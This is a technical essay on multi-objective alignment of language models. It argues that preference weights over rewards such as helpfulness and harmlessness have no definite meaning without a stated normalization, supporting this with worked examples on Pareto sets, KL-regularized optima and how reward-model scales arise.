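# Why preference weights in multi-objective alignment mean nothing without a stated normalization

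## Objectives, weights and the Pareto front

Multi-objective alignment trains or steers a language model toward several goals at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The goals often conflict, since the fullest answer to a question about poisons may also be the most dangerous. Developers therefore measure each goal with its own numerical score, multiply each score by a preference weight, and add the results. The weights are non-negative and usually sum to one.

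Suppose two research groups each publish a model trained with weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. When asked which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the first model gives a full list with reasons, and the second declines to answer. This can happen without either group making an error, because the same weights define different training objectives when the scores are on different scales. The first group's scores for both goals run from 0 to 1, while the second group's harmlessness scores run from 0 to 10, so its 0.3 multiplies much larger numbers.

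Published methods differ in whether they normalize scores before applying the weights. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), Lee, Cho and Park train a model on the raw scores from the scoring models. MO-ODPO, an earlier method by Gupta and colleagues, first rescales each score to roughly the interval from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.7 therefore means something different in each method.

### Policies, rewards and Pareto dominance

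An *objective* is a quantity on which the developers want the model to score well. A *policy* is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. One network can implement several policies, because a different instruction in the prompt changes the probabilities.

A reward function attaches a number to a prompt and a response. In alignment work it is usually a *reward model*, a second network that developers train to score responses on one objective. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, set out the standard recipe. People see two responses to the same prompt $x$ and pick the better one, $y^+$, over the worse one, $y^-$. Training then adjusts the reward model $r$ to make

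$$\sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

as large as possible across the whole collection of comparisons (strictly, the sum of its logarithms). The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the result is the predicted probability that people prefer $y^+$. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula.

Some rewards are fixed rules and need no learning. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) scores brevity in a mathematics task this way: a wrong answer earns zero, and a correct one earns 1 minus its length as a fraction of 256 tokens (word pieces). The paper also uses three different reward models under the name "helpfulness", one for each of three tasks, so a reader cannot tell from an objective's name how it was measured.

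The *expected reward* of a policy on an objective is its average reward over the prompts and over the responses it gives to them. With two objectives, every policy comes down to a pair of numbers. Here are three invented policies:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 4 |

One policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. No policy in the table dominates any other, because each move that gains helpfulness loses harmlessness. B would dominate a fourth policy at (2, 3), which has the same harmlessness as B but scores one point lower on helpfulness. A policy is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no available policy dominates it. The *Pareto set* contains all such policies, and the *Pareto front* contains the reward values they reach. If A, B and C are the only available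 policies, the Pareto set is {A, B, C} and the front is the points (4, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4).

Authors do not always distinguish the Pareto front from the Pareto set. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines the front as a set of policies, whereas Lee and colleagues use the term only for the values. The distinction matters because changing the scale used to measure an objective moves the front but doesn't change the set.

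Dominance compares helpfulness only with helpfulness and harmlessness only with harmlessness, so it cannot pick a winner among A, B and C. The usual way to pick one is *linear scalarization*, which replaces the separate rewards with their weighted sum. With a *weight vector* of (0.7, 0.3), A scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, narrowly beating B at 3.0, while C scores 1.9. With equal weights, B wins with 3.0 against 2.5 for each of the others. B wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is between one third and two thirds. A wins above that range and C wins below it.

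If every weight is positive, the policy with the highest weighted sum is in the Pareto set. A policy that dominated it would have at least as much of every reward and more of at least one, so its weighted sum would be higher. This argument fails if a weight is zero. At weights (1, 0), a policy at (4, 0) ties with A, even though A dominates it.

The weights fix an *exchange rate* between rewards, which is how many units of one reward can be lost for each unit gained of another before the weighted sum falls. At (0.7, 0.3), a gain of one point of helpfulness offsets a loss of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33, points of harmlessness. Moving from B to A gains one point of helpfulness and loses two of harmlessness, so it raises the weighted sum. At equal weights the rate is one for one, and the same move lowers the sum.

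### The training objective

Developers rarely maximize the weighted sum alone. The standard objective also charges the policy for moving away from the model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x, y)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is a response that the policy generates, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and responses. Objective $k$, one of $K$, has reward $r_k$ and weight $w_k$. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is typically the model before this stage of training.

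KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses, and the objective averages this over prompts. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the new policy favours responses that were improbable under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the trained model from moving too far from the reference while it is optimised for reward.

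The penalty can change which policy ranks higher. A beat B by only 0.1 at weights (0.7, 0.3). With $\beta$ = 0.2, B overtakes A if A's KL divergence from the reference exceeds B's by more than 0.5.

The objective has an exact solution when nothing restricts the form of the policy, and Lee and colleagues write it out:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x, y)\Big)$$

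The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with the weighted reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one response leads another by $\beta$ in weighted reward, its odds against the other rise by a factor of $e$, roughly 2.7. So $\beta$ is measured in the same units as the weighted reward. Lee and colleagues list a KL coefficient of 0.2, while Kim and colleagues use 0.01 for their mathematics task and drop the penalty in another experiment. We cannot conclude from these coefficients alone that Lee and colleagues' model stayed closer to its starting point, because the rewards in each case are on a different scale.

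Training a finite network for a finite number of updates only approximates this solution. In the formula, however, each weight $w_k$ affects the policy only through the product $w_k r_k$, relative to $\beta$.

### Stating weights and sweeping them

Weights have two uses. In the first, a user states them in advance and expects the model's behaviour to match. Lee and colleagues put the weights in the prompt, with instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful," and train a single model to respond to any such mixture. When they ask it which animals one can hunt for fun, with all the weight on helpfulness, it lists deer, ducks, rabbits and larger game. With equal weights, it gives a similar list and adds advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declines to answer.

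In the other use, a developer tries many weight vectors to see what trade-offs are possible. Lee and colleagues also do this, moving from (0.0, 1.0) to (1.0, 0.0) in steps of 0.1, measuring the average rewards at each of the eleven settings, and plotting the results as a curve. Training a separate model for each setting took them about 102 GPU hours, compared with about 9 for a single model that takes the preference weights from its prompt.

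The division is older than language models. Roijers and colleagues distinguish cases by when the weights become known. In their example, a public transport system has to balance travel time against pollution, which has a price because the operator must buy credits for it. If the price is known and stable, one plan is enough. If it changes daily, the planner needs a set of plans prepared in advance that includes the best one for each possible price. If nobody can put a price on some consideration, such as a beautiful view that a new train line would spoil, people can compare the finished plans and choose among them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) similarly recommends methods that produce a single policy when preferences are fully known and unlikely to change, and methods that produce many policies otherwise.

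Kim and colleagues point out that a language model developer may be unable to name suitable weights before seeing the resulting models. Liu and colleagues raise the same problem for users, who would have to decide how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness for a question on a sensitive political topic.

Misunderstanding what a weight means is a bigger problem for a user who sets one directly than for a developer who sweeps over many. The developer can choose a point on the curve by its rewards, or by reading sample responses, and treat the weight as little more than a label. A user who types "80% harmless" has only the number to guide the choice.

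### Relative importance, or value per unit

Recent papers mostly describe a preference weight as a degree of importance. Kim and colleagues write that a weight vector specifies "the relative importance of a fixed set of reward functions". Liu and colleagues also describe weights in terms of relative importance, as do Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Meta-Aligner*. Read this way, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 describe someone who cares a little more than twice as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness.

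Roijers and colleagues instead define each weight in a linear scalarization as "how much one unit of value for the corresponding objective contributes" to the total. In their example, a mine yields several minerals. The rewards are kilos of each mineral, the weights are (normalized) prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is the worth of everything the mine produces.

A preference weight, like a price per kilo, is a poor guide to importance. Gold costs far more per kilo than iron, but a mine that produces a lot of iron and a trace of gold may earn most of its income from the iron. The price also depends on the unit, since gold's price per gram is a thousandth of its price per kilo. This causes no confusion in a mineral market because prices are listed with their units. Reward models have no such familiar unit, so a weight of 0.7 "per point of helpfulness" doesn't specify how much helpfulness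 a point represents.

To be fair to the newer papers, the survey contains both descriptions. A few pages before the definition, Roijers and colleagues write that a weight in a linear combination quantifies relative importance. But the arithmetic supports the per-unit reading, because the weighted sum multiplies a weight by a quantity of reward and includes no separate measure of how much anyone cares.

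Reading the weights as importance can still be roughly right if somebody first puts the rewards on comparable scales. A *normalization* is a stated rule for doing this by shifting and rescaling each reward before the weights apply. In their mathematics task, Kim and colleagues took the raw helpfulness reward to run from −25.38 to 11.06 and the brevity reward from 0.00 to 0.73, a span about fifty times smaller. They mapped both to the interval from 0 to 1 before weighting, which gives them some basis for describing the weights as importance. However, this step appears among the implementation details, and the formula that introduces the weights uses unnormalized rewards, as do the corresponding formulas of Liu and colleagues and Xu and colleagues.

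Without normalization, equal weights can give objectives very unequal influence. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) reports an experiment without normalization in which weights of one third each on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty corresponded to predicted shares of influence of 52, 39 and 9 percent.

Kim and colleagues warn that if a user considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness, the policy at weights (0.75, 0.25) may not behave as the user intended. In one of their examples, behavior also did not change evenly with the weights. Asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, a model gave nearly the same answer at (0.5, 0.5) as at (0, 1), but a clearly different one at about (0.70, 0.30). This is a single prompt, and the method blends separately trained models as they generate text, so the scale of the rewards may not be the cause. People may also mean something other than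 an exchange rate when they call one goal three times as important as another. But the weighted sum itself creates a more basic problem of scale. A preference weight in multi-objective alignment has no definite meaning unless whoever reports it also states the normalization of the rewards it multiplies.

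## How rescaling one reward changes the policy a weight selects

Rescaling a reward can change which efficient policy a given weight vector selects, but it does not change which policies are efficient. The three invented policies from the previous section illustrate both facts. Their helpfulness and harmlessness scores, in that order, are (4, 1) for A, (3, 3) for B and (1, 4) for C.

### Why the Pareto set stays the same

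Replace each reward $r_i$ by $a_i r_i + b_i$, where $a_i$ is positive. The multiplier $a_i$ changes the size of the unit and the offset $b_i$ moves the zero point, as in a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Let $R_i(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ on objective $i$. An average converts in the same way as the numbers behind it, so the new expected reward is $R_i'(\pi) = a_i R_i(\pi) + b_i$. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\rho$, the offset cancels:

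$$R_i'(\pi) - R_i'(\rho) = a_i\,\big(R_i(\pi) - R_i(\rho)\big)$$

Because $a_i$ is positive, the new difference has the same sign as the old one. So $\pi$ is at least as good as $\rho$ on every objective and strictly better on at least one after the conversion exactly when it was before. The conversion therefore preserves every dominance relation, and with them the Pareto set, but it moves the front. For example, if we multiply helpfulness by 10, the front's points become (40, 1), (30, 3) and (10, 4).

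The proof requires the same multiplier for every prompt. An offset may differ between prompts, since it adds the same amount to every policy's average. A multiplier that differs between prompts makes some prompts count more than others, which can change which policy dominates. Suppose two policies are equally harmless. On two prompts, the first scores 1 and 0 for helpfulness, and the second scores 0 and 2. The second policy dominates because its average is higher. If only the first prompt's scores are tripled, the first policy has the higher average and dominates instead.

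### Why the selected policy can change

The weighted sum of the converted rewards is

$$\sum_i w_i R_i'(\pi) = \sum_i (w_i a_i)\, R_i(\pi) + \sum_i w_i b_i$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is a weighted sum of the original rewards, with weights proportional to $w_i a_i$ instead of $w_i$. Multiplying helpfulness by 10 at equal weights therefore ranks policies the same way as keeping the original scores and using weights of (10/11, 1/11). The weight on helpfulness is then about 0.91, well above the two thirds at which A overtakes B.

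| Policy | Original scores, weights (1/2, 1/2) | Helpfulness × 10, weights (1/2, 1/2) | Helpfulness × 10, weights (1/11, 10/11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | **20.5** | 4.55 |
| B | **3.0** | 16.5 | **5.45** |
| C | 2.5 | 7.0 | 4.55 |

The last column restores the original choice. To find weights that undo a conversion, divide each weight by its multiplier and then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

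$$w_i' = \frac{w_i / a_i}{s}, \qquad s = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{a_j}$$

Here the divided weights are 0.05 and 0.5, so $s$ is 0.55 and the new weights are 1/11 and 10/11. Every sum in the last column is $1/s$, or about 1.82, times the matching sum in the first, so the original ranking returns, including the tie between A and C.

Dividing by $s$ doesn't change which policy is best here, because only the ratios between weights matter. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove this in one line in *Trade-off Invariance for Weighted Scalarizations in Multi-Objective Optimization*. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number multiplies the whole sum by that number, so the same policy stays best.

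The choice in this example changes well before the factor reaches 10. At equal weights, B wins only while the multiplier on helpfulness is between one half and 2. How much rescaling it takes to change the choice depends on the shape of the front, and Klemenc and Scagliotti give an extreme case in which the front is a straight line. In terms of rewards, suppose the available policies score $(t, 1-t)$ for every $t$ from 0 to 1. At equal weights they all tie, and at any other weights the weighted sum selects one end of the line. Weights of (0.49, 0.51) select the policy at (0, 1), but if the first reward is scaled up by 5 percent, the same weights select the policy that originally scored (1, 0).

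Rescaling also changes the results of a sweep over weights. With the original scores, eleven settings from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1 select C four times, B three times and A four times. After multiplication by 10, they select C once, B once and A nine times. With a multiplier of 100, B wins only when the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.005 and 0.02, so the sweep misses it. The developer would see only two policies on the front, although the Pareto set still has three.

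Recent papers on other kinds of neural network report the same result. Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, study training with one main goal and several secondary ones, such as keeping a network accurate while compressing it. They state as a corollary that weighted-sum methods are not scale invariant, and their own method divides out the size of each objective's gradient before combining the directions. *ParetoSlider* (2026), which concerns image generators, notes that when developers add raw rewards together, a reward that varies more between outputs gets more influence than its weight suggests. This fits the algebra above, where an offset cancels and only differences between outputs count. A reward that is always close to 1,000 therefore has almost no influence, despite its large values.

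### The ratio of two weights has units

The exchange rate $w_1/w_2$ is measured in points of harmlessness per point of helpfulness. Multiplying the helpfulness reward by 10 turns each old point into ten new ones. Equal weights now value each new point at one point of harmlessness, so an old point is worth ten instead of one. To keep the original rate, the ratio has to fall from 1 to 1/10, which gives the weights (1/11, 10/11).

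*Survey of multi-objective optimization methods for engineering* (Marler and Arora, 2004) defines a trade-off as the change in one objective divided by the change in another. From B, the trade-off is two points of harmlessness per point of helpfulness toward A and half a point toward C, so B wins whenever the ratio of the helpfulness weight to the harmlessness weight is between 1/2 and 2. Multiplying helpfulness by 10 changes those limits to 1/20 and 1/5. A ratio of 1 is now far above the range, so the same weights no longer select B.

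The same per-unit reading of weights is standard when assessing whether a drug's benefits justify its risks. According to *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (2021), a weight in the linear model is a scaling factor that relates an increment on one criterion to increments on the others.

Marler and Arora also separate a person's actual preferences among outcomes from the formula used to model them. In their survey, they particularly recommend transforming the objectives first, for example to remove their units, when people set weights in advance. They later examined what the weights in a weighted sum mean in terms of preferences, the Pareto set and the values of the objectives. They concluded that the method has fundamental deficiencies as a way to state preferences in advance, and offered guidelines to help people avoid using it blindly.

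### Adding the KL penalty

The discussion so far has covered only the weighted sum of rewards. The training objective also includes the KL penalty, which is not rescaled when the rewards are.

To see the consequences, we need the optimum that the previous section stated without proof. Fix a prompt and write $u(y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(x, y)$ for the weighted reward of response $y$. The task is to choose probabilities $\pi(y)$ that sum to one and maximize

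$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,u(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) solves this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, an extra unknown that enforces the condition on the sum. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$u(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

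Solving for the logarithm and exponentiating gives the stated formula, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(u(y)/\beta)/Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a softmax, the standard way of turning scores into probabilities, with each exponential weighted by its reference probability.

A zero derivative alone does not prove a maximum. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) completes the proof by rewriting the objective, for any policy $q$, as $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero when $q = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and the objective for any other policy is lower by $\beta$ times that policy's divergence from $\pi^*$.

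Offsets still cancel because they multiply every term by the same factor, but multipliers stay in the exponent and can change the policy. For example, suppose two responses score (1, 0) and (0, 1), the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, $\beta = 0.5$, and both weights are 0.5. Both responses have a weighted reward of 0.5, so each keeps its probability of 50 percent. Multiplying the first reward by 4 raises the first response's weighted reward to 2, which is 1.5 more than the second's. Its odds become $e^{1.5/0.5} = e^3$, or about 20 to 1, so its probability rises to about 95 percent.

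#### Correcting the weights also requires a new β

Without the penalty, the conversion formula undoes a change of scale completely. With the penalty, it does so only if $\beta$ changes too. Substituting the corrected weights into the weighted sum gives

$$\sum_i w_i' \,(a_i r_i) = \frac{1}{s}\sum_i w_i r_i$$

The ratios are right, but the sum is now $1/s$ times its original size. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* states that, for a single reward, multiplying the reward and the KL coefficient by the same positive number preserves the optimal policy. So the KL coefficient has to change from $\beta$ to $\beta/s$ to keep the original policy.

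In the two-response example, weights of (0.7, 0.3) on the original scores give the first response a probability of 69 percent. If the first reward is multiplied by 4, dividing its weight by 4 gives weights of 0.175 and 0.3, which sum to $s = 0.475$. Dividing both by $s$ gives corrected weights of about (0.37, 0.63). With these weights, the first response's probability is 84 percent if $\beta$ stays at 0.5, and returns to 69 percent if $\beta$ is raised to 0.5/0.475, or about 1.05.

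The alternative is to leave $\beta$ unchanged and use the divided weights 0.175 and 0.3 without making them sum to one. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, similarly find that weights corrected for a transformation of the rewards need not sum to one. Either way, the optimal policy depends on the weights, the multipliers and $\beta$ only through the quantities $w_i a_i/\beta$.

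#### The swept curve itself changes

When the objective includes a penalty with a fixed $\beta$, rescaling one reward changes the trade-off curve that a full sweep of weights traces out. Without a penalty, rescaling changes only which weight selects each point, so a fine enough sweep still traces out the same curve.

Suppose we add a third response that scores (0, 0), and the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third. With $\beta = 0.5$ and equal weights on the original scores, the optimal policy has expected rewards of (0.42, 0.42). If we multiply the first reward by 4 and sweep the weights again at the same $\beta$, weights of (0.2, 0.8) again make the first two responses equally likely. But the expected rewards in the original units are now (0.45, 0.45), which is better on both objectives. No weights in the original sweep produce this policy, because only equal weights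 give equal expected rewards there.

Both groups used the same training method, though a reader who saw the two curves in the same units might conclude that the second group's was better. The second policy's KL divergence from the reference is about 0.16, twice the first's 0.08, because larger rewards make the same $\beta$ a weaker penalty. Whether the gain in reward justifies the extra divergence depends on why the developers wanted the penalty.

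The same issue arises between methods even when the rewards are identical. Lee and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for their single model as for baselines that train a separate expert on each objective, but they point out that this does not make the effective penalties equal. An expert's optimum has a coefficient of $1/\beta$ on its one reward. In the single model, the behaviour common to all preferences has a coefficient of $\mu_m/\beta$ on reward $m$, where $\mu_m$ is the average weight on that objective during training. If two objectives each had an average weight of one half, each reward's coefficient would be half what it is in the corresponding expert. A single correction to $\beta$ works for all objectives only if their average weights are equal.

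### When more weight on an objective lowers its reward

A user who raises the weight on helpfulness presumably expects the model to become more helpful, or at least no less so. Without a penalty, the exact optimum always meets this expectation, whatever the scales. Keep the other weights fixed and raise $w_1$ by $\delta$. Let $\pi$ be the best policy before the change, $\rho$ the best one after it, and $S$ the weighted sum of all the other rewards. Then

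$$w_1 R_1(\pi) + S(\pi) \;\ge\; w_1 R_1(\rho) + S(\rho)$$

$$(w_1+\delta) R_1(\rho) + S(\rho) \;\ge\; (w_1+\delta) R_1(\pi) + S(\pi)$$

Adding the two lines and cancelling leaves $\delta\,(R_1(\rho) - R_1(\pi)) \ge 0$, so $\rho$ scores at least as well as $\pi$ on the first objective. Dividing all the weights by their new total doesn't change the selected policy, since only their ratios matter. With three or more objectives, the argument holds only if the other weights keep their proportions to one another.

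The proof still works with a KL penalty if we include the penalty in $S$ and keep every other weight fixed. But it can fail if we then divide the weights by their new total so that they sum to one. Raising $w_1$ then lowers $w_2$, which weakens the second reward relative to the penalty coefficient $\beta$. If the second reward also favours helpful responses, raising $w_1$ can make the policy less helpful.

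Calculus shows exactly when this happens. Differentiating the softmax formula gives $\partial \log \pi^*(y)/\partial w_j = (r_j - \mathbb{E}[r_j])/\beta$, and it follows that the expected value of $r_i$ changes with $w_j$ at the rate $\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)/\beta$. With two objectives and $w_2 = 1 - w_1$,

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[r_1]}{d w_1} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_1) - \mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2)}{\beta}$$

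The variance and covariance are computed over the current optimal policy's responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. The rate is negative when the correlation between the rewards, multiplied by the standard deviation of $r_2$, exceeds the standard deviation of $r_1$. If the correlation is 0.5, for example, the standard deviation of $r_2$ has to be more than twice that of $r_1$.

In a small example, a good response scores (1, 10) and a bad one (0, 0), the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta$ is 5. The objectives do not conflict.

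| Weight on objective 1 | Probability of the good response, and expected $r_1$ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.55 |

Putting all the weight on the first objective gives the worst result for that objective. If we divide the second reward by 10, both rewards score the good response 1 and the bad one 0, and the probability of the good response is 0.55 at every weight, so the decline came entirely from the difference in scale.

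Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, study the same softmax optimum and find that giving an objective more weight always improves it. This is consistent with the table above because they include the KL penalty in each objective, so the first one is $\mathbb{E}[r_1] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$. In the table, this quantity rises from about −0.76 to 0.53 as the weight goes from 0 to 1, even though the expected reward falls, because the penalty falls by more. A user who asks for helpfulness probably cares about the reward alone, which the result does not guarantee will rise.

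The gap $\mathbb{E}[r_1] - \mathbb{E}[r_2]$ also never falls as the first objective gets more weight, because its rate of change is $\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2)/\beta$, which cannot be negative. In the table, it rises from about −7.9 to −4.9. The extra weight therefore shifts the balance toward the first objective, measured in the rewards' current units, but both expected rewards can fall in the process.

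The same variance controls how quickly a policy moves along the front during a sweep. Jiang and colleagues derive the speed, with the KL charge again included in each objective and $w$ as the weight on the first:

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}\;\mathrm{Var}(r_1 - r_2)$$

Changing the scale of either reward changes the variance, both directly and through the policy, and so changes where equal steps in weight produce large steps in behaviour. Jiang and colleagues trained a small language model to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for quality and one for factual faithfulness, at a $\beta$ of 0.05. When they spaced the weights evenly, the longest gap along the front was on average about six times the shortest. Behaviour therefore changed unevenly with the weights, but they did not vary the reward scales in this test, so it does not show how much of the unevenness came from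 scale.

Covariances matter during training as well as at the optimum. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, consider a single small update that maximizes the weighted reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. To first order, reward $m$ rises if its covariance with the weighted sum is positive and falls if it is negative. That covariance is $\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$, so a larger multiplier on any $r_j$ enlarges its term. In the earlier example of two responses scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1), equal weights give both the same weighted sum, so neither reward changes. Multiplying the second reward by 4 makes every update shift probability to the second response, until the first reward is close to zero.

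Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With a plain weighted sum, accuracy peaked and then fell by 0.149, to 0.358, while the other two improved. A controller that raised an objective's weight whenever its covariance became too low reduced the fall to 0.101. This supports the covariance explanation, but scale was not the only influence. When they repeated the training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most of the nine existing methods they tested for combining rewards improved all three objectives, whereas nearly all of them had lost accuracy on the first model. The covariances depend on which responses a model tends to give. Stating the scale of the rewards therefore makes clear what a weight specifies, but it is not enough to predict how a particular model will respond to the training.

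### Transformations that are not linear

The invariance proof covers multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, but not every transformation that preserves order. For example, squaring positive scores keeps the ranking of individual responses but can change the ranking of averages.

Suppose one policy always gives responses with a helpfulness of 3, and another gives 0 half the time and 5 the other half. If they are equally harmless, the first dominates, with an average of 3 against 2.5. Squaring the helpfulness scores changes the averages to 9 and 12.5, so the second dominates. If these are the only two policies available, the Pareto set changes from only the first policy to only the second. No adjustment of weights can undo this, because squaring changes what the average measures.

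*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) transforms a reward with an increasing function whose slope at score $r$ is $k F(r)^{k-1}$, where $F(r)$ is the share of the optimal policy's responses that score $r$ or less and $k$ is greater than 1. The slope is close to zero for the lowest scores and close to $k$ for the highest, so the function compresses differences between poor responses and stretches differences between good ones. Ordinary training on the transformed reward, with $\beta$ unchanged, has the same optimum as training for the best score among $k$ attempts. A developer who applied such a function as a "rescaling" would switch from rewarding typical responses to rewarding the occasional excellent one.

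*ParetoSlider* proves that minimizing a weighted sum of training losses, one per objective, gives a result that is Pareto-optimal in those losses, but notes that this does not directly establish Pareto optimality in the original expected rewards.

### Aren't weights meaningful once the rewards are fixed?

A developer could reasonably object that this concern about rescaling is irrelevant. If the reward models and $\beta$ are fixed and nobody rescales the rewards, weights of (0.7, 0.3) specify exactly one training objective.

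Klemenc and Scagliotti prove that, without a penalty, all the optimal policies have the same expected rewards for almost every vector of positive weights. With two objectives, the exceptions are at most a countable set of weight ratios. For A, B and C, the exceptions are the ratios 1/2 and 2, where B ties with one of its neighbours. With a penalty, the softmax formula gives a single optimal policy at every weight.

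The reward model files and any processing applied before the weights fix the scale, so a developer who publishes both has stated it fully. If the developer publishes only the weights and the names of the objectives, readers don't know the scale, but they can still compare two weight vectors on the same rewards. Going from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3) multiplies the exchange rate by 2.33 in any units, though readers cannot tell what the rate was to begin with.

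Reward models tend to change. Suppose the developer replaces the helpfulness reward model with a newer one that ranks responses identically but doubles every difference between their scores. If the weights stay at (0.7, 0.3) and $\beta$ is unchanged, training has the same optimum as the old reward model would give with weights of about (0.82, 0.18) and a $\beta$ about 40 percent lower.

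## What sets the scale of a reward

The scale of a reward model's scores can change even when people's preferences do not. Longer training or more agreement among annotators can spread the scores further apart. Many training algorithms then rescale the rewards separately for each prompt.

### Scores learned from comparisons

The formula that most reward models use to learn from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. In full, the probability that people prefer response $y$ to response $z$ is

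$$P(y \succ z \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,z))}}$$

Only the difference between scores matters, so comparisons don't fix the zero point. But multiplying the scores changes the prediction. A gap of 1 means that people prefer $y$ 73 percent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. The formula therefore gives scores a unit, since each extra point multiplies the odds by $e$, or about 2.7.

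The unit of a learned reward comes from an assumption about noise. Suppose an annotator's impression of a response is its true quality $u$ plus a random error, and the annotator picks the response with the better impression. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) of width $s$, the probability of picking $y$ over $z$ is $\sigma\big((u(y) - u(z))/s\big)$. The learned score is then $u/s$ plus an arbitrary offset. If the annotators become half as noisy, the differences between scores double, even though people value the responses the same as before.

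A gap between scores therefore measures how reliably people agree on a ranking. Suppose 99 percent of annotators agree on which of two answers is shorter, but only 60 percent agree on which is less harmful. The brevity gap is $\log(0.99/0.01)$, or about 4.6, and the harmlessness gap is $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. At equal weights, the difference in brevity counts about eleven times as much as the difference in harm, even though the annotators may care far more about harm.

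These gaps assume many judgments of each pair. If each pair has only one judgment, and the network is flexible enough to rank every pair correctly, no finite set of scores minimizes the training loss. The loss for a pair, $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$, is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, so stretching all the scores always lowers it. The spread keeps growing until the developers stop training or a regularization term, which penalizes large values, offsets the reduction in loss. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\text{gap}^2$, the best gap for a single pair is about 1.6 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 3.4 at $\lambda = 0.01$. Lowering $\lambda$, which has nothing to do with preferences, roughly doubles the scale without changing the ranking.

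### Scores learned from ratings

Some reward models learn from ratings instead. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe both methods in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. In the second, annotators rate each response on several attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and training minimizes the squared difference between the model's scores and those ratings. The rating scale sets both the zero point and the unit. If annotators make the same judgments on a 0–100 scale instead of a 0–4 scale, the scores become 25 times larger.

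A rating point is easier to interpret than a unit of annotator noise, but a point of correctness may not be worth the same as a point of verbosity. The spread of the scores also depends on how well the model can predict the ratings. Minimizing squared error pulls each score toward the average rating of similar responses. A model that explains a quarter of the variance in the ratings produces scores with half the standard deviation of the ratings, so a hard-to-predict attribute has less influence at the same weight.

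Zhang and colleagues train one network to produce both comparison and attribute scores, and one version of their system averages the two. The comparison score is in units of annotator noise and the attribute score is in rating points, so averaging them sets an exchange rate that depends on how the developers trained each part. They also prove a lower bound on the average attribute score in terms of the comparison score, with a conversion factor that depends on statistics of the training data. In their tests, the averaged score performed about as well as the comparison score alone, so the arbitrary exchange rate did no obvious harm there.

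### Comparisons that cover several objectives at once

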